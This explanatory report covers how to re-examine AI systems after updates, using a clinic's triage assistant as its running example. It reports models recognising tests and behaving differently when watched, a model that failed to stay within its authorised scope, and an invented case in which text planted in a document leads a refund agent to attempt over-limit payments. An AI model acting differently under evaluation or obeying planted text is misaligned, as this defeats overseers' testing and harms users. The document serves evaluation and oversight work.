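The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements, after a "substantial modification". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes the provider defined and documented in the first assessment are exempt. The Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be, so a provider cannot be sure in advance which updates will require a new assessment. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

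Three other sets of rules combine triggers in different ways: the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025), US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons (2023 edition), and UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates in vehicles, including automated vehicles.

| Rule | What triggers an examination | Evidence required | Who examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A substantial modification of a high-risk system | A new conformity assessment | The provider or an independent body, depending on the system |
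| EU code of practice | Preset points in a model's development and use, or doubts about an earlier risk assessment | Model evaluations and an updated report to the EU's AI Office | The provider, in many cases with outside evaluators |
| Directive 3000.09 | Any change after initial operational testing | Regression tests of safety features, and further tests of new operating states | Military testers, with a new review by senior officials if the system differs substantially |
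| UN Regulation No. 156 | An update that affects an approved vehicle system | An assessment of what the update changes and whether the vehicle still complies | The manufacturer, and the approval authority where the approval is affected |

Two of these rules also set time limits. Under the code of practice, providers update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model has not changed. Under the UN regulation, the certificate for a manufacturer's update process lasts at most three years. Renewing it does not show that the latest software drives safely, because it covers only the update process. Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An annual audit that tested only the current version would have the same gap as the clinics' January check.

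The companies that develop the largest models decide for themselves when to examine a model again. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment when the effective computing power used to develop a model had grown fourfold, or when six months of further training and other improvements had accumulated. The second condition covered small changes that add up. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and risk reports. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers new models that extend the frontier, updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability, and changes in how people can use an existing model if those changes make an earlier report inapplicable. Google DeepMind's framework of 2025 calls for regular evaluation of its most powerful models, and of any model that may be far more capable than earlier ones.

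These company rules mainly concern severe dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. An update could make a model worse at recognising heart attacks without increasing those dangers. The clinics therefore cannot treat a supplier's decision not to re-evaluate as evidence that their own assistant is still competent.

### How customers learn of a change

The simplest protection is *version pinning*, which means requesting a dated version of a model instead of a general name that always leads to the newest one. The clinics can then choose when to move to a new version, until the supplier retires the old one. Even when the version is pinned, the supplier may still change filters, hardware or the software that runs the model.

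A contract can require notice of such changes, but a notice is useful only if it reaches the right person in time. Eglovitch reports that 74% of the 43 FDA-authorised plans included a way to notify users. Of those, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, which a nurse who has used the product for a year is unlikely to reread. Notices in the product were used by 33%, written messages sent directly to users by 30%, and release notes by 18%.

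The clinics can also look for changes themselves by comparing the assistant's answers over time:

1. On the day they approve a version, they run a fixed set of messages 20 times each and save the answers.
2. They later run the same messages again with the same instructions and settings.
3. For each message, they measure how far the shares of "emergency", "same-day" and "routine" have moved, and add up the differences.
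4. They shuffle the old and new answers to each message at random, thousands of times, and calculate the total again for each shuffle. If fewer than 1 shuffle in 1,000 gives a total as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The clinics need a strict threshold because they repeat the comparison. Testing daily at the usual 5% threshold would give them about 18 false alarms a year, while a 0.1% threshold would give them about one every three years.

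The number and choice of messages determine which changes the test can detect. If a change affects 1% of messages, a random set of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including an affected one, while a set of 300 has about a 95% chance. Borderline messages are especially useful because a slight change in the model can move them from one class to another. An alarm means that the answers have changed, but they may not have become worse.

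*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used a related test to compare the answers of Llama models on commercial services with answers from Meta's published weights. In 11 of 31 cases, the service produced a different distribution of answers. When a supplier keeps its weights secret, customers can compare new answers only with those they saved earlier.

### After a failed check

If a new version fails but the approved one still performs acceptably, the clinics can keep the approved one. Their contract must let them keep using it with patients, not just for comparisons, and they must check that the supplier still repairs its security faults. They should settle both points before testing, because a deadline for retiring the approved version would put pressure on them to accept a poor new one.

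In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had begun releasing the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month, so it could withhold the new one without withdrawing a public product. In 2025, the company had released an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts and had to reverse it within days. The comparison supports testing before release, but in both cases OpenAI was testing its own product and could decide how much weight to give the results.

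Keeping the old version does not help if it has the same fault. This can happen when examiners add a new type of scenario, or when the patients have changed and the assistant has not. The clinics then have to narrow the assistant's scope or withdraw it.

Narrowing the scope must prevent the harm, not just reduce the number of people exposed to it. If the assistant misjudges chest pain, offering it to only 5% of patients leaves those patients at the same risk. Srivastava therefore requires a safeguard outside the model that blocks the dangerous outcome and has passed its own tests. In his invented example, text planted in a document leads the refund agent to attempt a payment above its limit in 3 of 20 tests. After engineers add a separate check on the payment server, the agent still makes such attempts, but none of 60 forced attempts succeeds. Even then, he allows only a 30-day pilot on 5%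 of customers' requests, because there is no evidence yet from real use.

The clinics could add ordinary code that sends every message containing "chest" or "breathing" to a nurse. They would have to test it on real messages, since some patients describe a heart attack without using either word. If the code missed too many of these messages, the clinics would have to withdraw the assistant. Nurses would then sort all 200 messages a day, which would take ten hours at three minutes each, so the clinics need to arrange that cover before they depend on the assistant.

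## What do sampled scenarios miss?

If a system passes every scenario, a larger sample can rule out lower failure rates, but only for situations like those in the sample. It does not help if the scenarios leave out a kind of situation, or if the system or the people around it behave differently in real use.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and stay stopped until the signals are off. In September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began stopping for such buses and then driving on while the signals were still on. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, Waymo attributes this fault to an update.

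The cars already had a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The update, first released on 20 August, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a waiting car as blocking the bus, so the car moved off to clear the road. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

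Most cars received the update in mid-September, and Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo then validated a fix and installed it in stages on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

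The violations continued. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office, cites 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented by late November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports the district's complaint that five of them happened after Waymo gave assurance on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars in those five incidents may not have had the fix yet, because the installation took until 17 November. But the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

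One of the later cases had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. Its software sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. An examiner of judgement would want the software to stop and request help, as it did, so a test that supplied the right answer to the query would have recorded a pass.

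On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Neither statement shows how well the fix worked. Most incidents could have happened after the fix even if the monthly rate had dropped, because the faulty version was in wide use for about two months and the repaired one for almost a year. Violations could also have occurred without citations.

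The recall report does not describe the scenarios in which Waymo tested the update or the fix. Those scenarios may have included many school buses and still missed the fault, for instance if each one ended once the car had stopped. In that case, running a thousand more of the same kind would not have revealed it.

The best response is to turn incidents into new scenarios. The Independent reports that Waymo and the school district worked together to collect data on the buses' light patterns in different conditions. New scenarios guard against a known fault, but the next fault may be elsewhere. In 2026, Waymo had to recall cars because they could drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026), and again because they could enter closed-off stretches of motorway (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). While it worked on the flooding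 fault, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions, which narrowed the cars' scope.

Drawing scenarios from real logs also helps, because logs contain situations that no examiner would think of. But a log covers only the period when it was recorded. A driving log from the summer holidays would contain few school buses, and the clinics' messages from July would contain few cases of influenza.

### From one task to another

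Examiners make a larger inference when they conclude from a system's success at one task that it will succeed at another. Reynolds calls such an inference *projectible* if there is enough evidence for that particular extension. He starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined before a certain date is green, which supports the claim that all emeralds are green. The same observations fit equally well with the claim that all emeralds are "grue", a made-up property that an emerald has if it is green and was first examined before that date, or if it is blue and was not. The two claims therefore imply different colors for any emerald not examined before that date.

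The clinics' 299 passes likewise fit both the claim that the assistant sorts messages well and the narrower claim that it does so when the patient puts the main symptom first. If every message in the sample puts it first, testing 3,000 more from the same source will not show whether the broader claim is true. To find out, the examiners have to move the symptom to the end and test the assistant again. They use background knowledge to choose which of the countless possible changes to try, so they may still overlook the one that matters.

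Suppose the supplier cites the model's high marks in medical examinations. The table uses the five fields that Reynolds says must match to compare that evidence with the clinics' use of the assistant.

| Field | Supplier's test | Use at the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The language model alone | The assistant, its safeguards and a nurse |
| Population | Examination questions | Text messages from registered adults |
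| Conditions | The question contains the relevant facts | The patient may leave facts out |
| Outcome | Share of correct answers | Whether patients get the right care in time |
| Period | One week in March | The months after approval |

A second favourable study does not always make up for such mismatches. In one of Reynolds's hypothetical examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a research tool. Neither study measured omissions, so the two results together do not show that the finished memos are reliable. If the tool fails to find a controlling case for 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations they see, a fifth of the memos are wrong.

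Something similar has happened with real products. The makers of some legal research tools had advertised them as free of invented content because they search reliable databases. In a 2025 evaluation that Reynolds cites, tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each produced false or unsupported statements for more than 17% of queries.

Two results can also match in all five fields and still give a wrong prediction when combined. Suppose that in 1,000 replies, the clinics' old assistant makes 90 errors and the new one makes 10. The nurse reviews both sets and catches 90 of the 100 errors. It is tempting to conclude that only one of the new assistant's 10 errors will reach a patient. But the correct calculation is

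P(error reaches patient | version) = P(error | version) × P(nurse misses it | error, version)

and the last term may differ between versions. If the old assistant's errors are crude, the nurse might catch 88 of the 90. If the new one's are fluent and plausible, she might catch 2 of the 10. The update then cuts errors from 90 to 10 and raises the number that reach patients from 2 to 8.

Reynolds argues from principles and examples, and does not measure how often such chains fail in practice. Some benchmark scores may well predict performance in use, but somebody has to check whether they do. Testing the complete system, including the nurse, on the clinics' own messages avoids the long chain and is often easier. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local result does not depend on the benchmark. However, another clinic with different nurses cannot use that result to predict how the system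 would perform there.

### Language models alone and people using them

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured one such gap directly in a randomised study at Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios to treat as their own.

1. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance.
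2. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.
3. The researchers assigned participants at random to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website.
4. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses for each group.
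5. They also gave the same scenarios directly to the language models.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming relevant conditions.

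The second row shows that part of the loss came before the model answered. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information. The rest of the loss came afterwards. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were right, and participants were not much better than chance at picking out the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

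Tests without human participants did not predict these results. For some conditions, models scored over 80% on medical licensing exam questions, while participants using those models scored below 20% on the scenarios. The researchers also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients chose the best course of action 57.3% of the time, and their scores on each scenario were only weakly related to those of real people. They also varied too little, since in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong.

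The fall from about 95% to about a third overstates the problem for triage. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours a model that names several over a participant who names one. Accuracy on the course of action, which matters more to the clinics, fell from 56.3% on average to at most 44.2%.

The models are also several generations old, because the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. Newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether people using them will do better. The participants were paid volunteers reading about an illness, without the fear or pain that might make a patient more careful or less coherent.

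Patients leave things out whether the model is old or new, and doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final diagnosis for 66 of them. If the clinics test the assistant only on complete descriptions, they do not test how well it questions patients, which is where much of the judgement is needed.

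Bean and colleagues recommend testing with a varied group of real users before release. Such tests can show whether people understand and follow the advice. These tests cannot safely include people having a heart attack, so the clinics would still depend on volunteers to act out the most dangerous cases.

### Recognising a test

People often behave better when they know an examiner is watching, and some language models can tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. In random pairs with one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

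This measures what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on how often models notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly. The scores also depended on which model had written the records of real use. This accounted for 11% of the variation, so some of the apparent recognition was a response to style.

Models vary widely in how often they mention a test unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Models that do not write out their reasoning mentioned one less than 1% of the time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Beam model made such remarks at similar rates in safety tests and in ordinary use, except in tests where a user tries to talk the model out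 of its safeguards. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The evidence conflicts on whether recognising a test changes a model's decisions, which is the important question for an approval. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one from 2025, altering models' internal signals of being in a test changed their behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. A 2026 study found that models which mention a test often behave more safely. Another found that inserting or deleting such remarks had at most a small effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models. The last two results are compatible, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also be the ones where the safe choice is most obvious. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise found only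 a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, but it examined the change in behaviour closely in just one model.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess how well aligned a leading model was because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results seemed unreliable.

Examiners can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares the UK AI Security Institute's simulated tasks with records of its own staff using a coding assistant. But some of the dangers the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to such models. A model that has this information could reasonably classify such a scenario as a likely test, however realistic the details are.

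The clinics are in a better position, because they can send old messages through the same channel as new ones. If the assistant still recognised half of the 299 messages as tests and handled them more carefully, nobody would know which ones to discard. Only the other 150 would be evidence about ordinary use, so the bound on its failure rate would rise from 1% to 2%.

### Questions the system has seen before

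Nica, Istrate and Povoa (2026) argue in *Passing is not entrusting* that a language model's examination mark does not establish clinical competence. One reason they give is contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. Suppose a model has seen 40% of the questions and answers all of those correctly, but gets only 70% of new questions right. Its score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%. Adding more questions from the same published source would make that score more precise, but it would still overstate the model's accuracy on new questions.

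An AI system can legitimately do well on a scenario because it learned from similar cases, as doctors do. It can also do well because it remembers the answer to that particular question, which won't help when the next patient writes. An examiner cannot tell the two apart from the score alone, and usually only the developer can search the training data for the question.

The clinics can avoid most of this by using messages that are newer than the model, keeping them hidden and replacing them regularly. Replacing them makes scores harder to compare, because a lower score on a new set may mean that the old messages had leaked or that the new ones are harder. The clinics therefore need to run an older version of the model on both sets to compare their difficulty. To stop the supplier from logging the hidden messages, they also need either a contract that forbids it or a copy of the model on their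 own computers.

New scenarios do not solve the other problems in this section. Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios for their study so that the models could not have memorised them. The models did very well on these scenarios when tested alone, but people using the models did not.

### Long use and many systems

Most scenarios end after one decision or one conversation, so they cannot show effects that build up. Suppose the clinics' nurses can answer 40 same-day messages a day and used to receive 38. A new version is slightly more cautious and sends them 44. Physicians who mark its decisions one at a time find each extra referral acceptable. But the queue grows by 4 a day, and after ten working days the nurses are a full day behind and no longer answer any message on the day it arrives.

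An examination on the day of approval also happens before patients learn which words get a faster reply and before nurses start checking less carefully.

Systems that each pass evaluation alone can still fail together. Suppose the hospital has its own AI agent for managing appointments, which moves the least urgent same-day patients to the next morning when the list is full. The clinics' assistant, unsure about the man with the tight chest, chooses same-day care because that should get him to a doctor within hours. Each decision is defensible by the standard used to test that system, but together they leave the man waiting overnight. Waymo's fault was similar on a smaller scale, because it came from an interaction between a new way of predicting traffic and an older rule about not blocking buses.

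Examiners can simulate a month of messages instead of a single one, and include the nurses' queue and the hospital's agent. The simulation would show the growing backlog, since the arithmetic is simple, but it would show a change in patients' habits only if the programmers had already guessed that change. The clinics will also rarely control the hospital's agent, which may be updated on a different day from their own assistant.

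For doctors, Nica and colleagues recommend adding long-term workplace assessments to the formal examination, though they concede that assessors differ and have few chances to observe directly. Updates add a further difficulty for AI systems. If a habit takes six months to form and the supplier updates the assistant monthly, six versions will have contributed to it, and examining the sixth will not show what the first five did.

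### Shadow running, staged release and monitoring

The clinics can close some of these gaps only by using the system on real cases. They can do this in steps, each of which exposes patients to more risk than the one before.

| Step | Who acts on the assistant's decision | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nobody, because the nurse decides without seeing it | Errors on today's messages | How patients answer its questions and follow its advice |
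| Supervised use | The nurse, who approves or changes each reply | Patients' reactions to approved replies | What happens when she checks less carefully |
| Release to a tenth of patients | Those patients | Common failures in unsupervised use | Rare failures, and overload that appears only at full scale |
| Full release with monitoring | All patients | Rare failures and slow effects | Harm that nobody notices or connects with the assistant |

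*Shadow running* deals well with several weaknesses of stored scenarios. The messages are new, so the model cannot have memorised them, and they arrive as they would in ordinary use, so little marks them as a test. In two weeks, the clinics would collect 2,800 of the assistant's decisions and compare them with the nurse's. But only about 28 would concern possible emergencies, and the comparison would miss any mistake that the nurse and the assistant both made.

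A *staged release* limits how many people a fault can hurt before somebody finds it, but it also makes the fault harder to find, because fewer people use the new version. Suppose the new version mishandles one message in 500. If a tenth of patients use it, it receives 140 messages in the first week, and the chance that the fault appears is about 24%. With a full release, the chance is 94%, but the expected number of patients affected is ten times as high. The clinics can improve on this byRELEASING the new version to all patients at some clinics first and keeping the other clinics on the old version. A growing queue would then be noticeable, and comparing it with queues at the other clinics would show whether the season was the cause.

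*Monitoring* depends on somebody seeing the error. NTSB notes that the bus in the January incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, so there was evidence from a source other than Waymo. Patients' ratings are a poor substitute for such evidence, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. A patient wrongly told to wait may be grateful for the quick reply. The clinics could instead check which patients went to hospital within two days of a "routine" classification. This would find some of the missed emergencies, but not patients who went to a hospital that shares no records with the clinics, or who died at home before anyone looked at the message.
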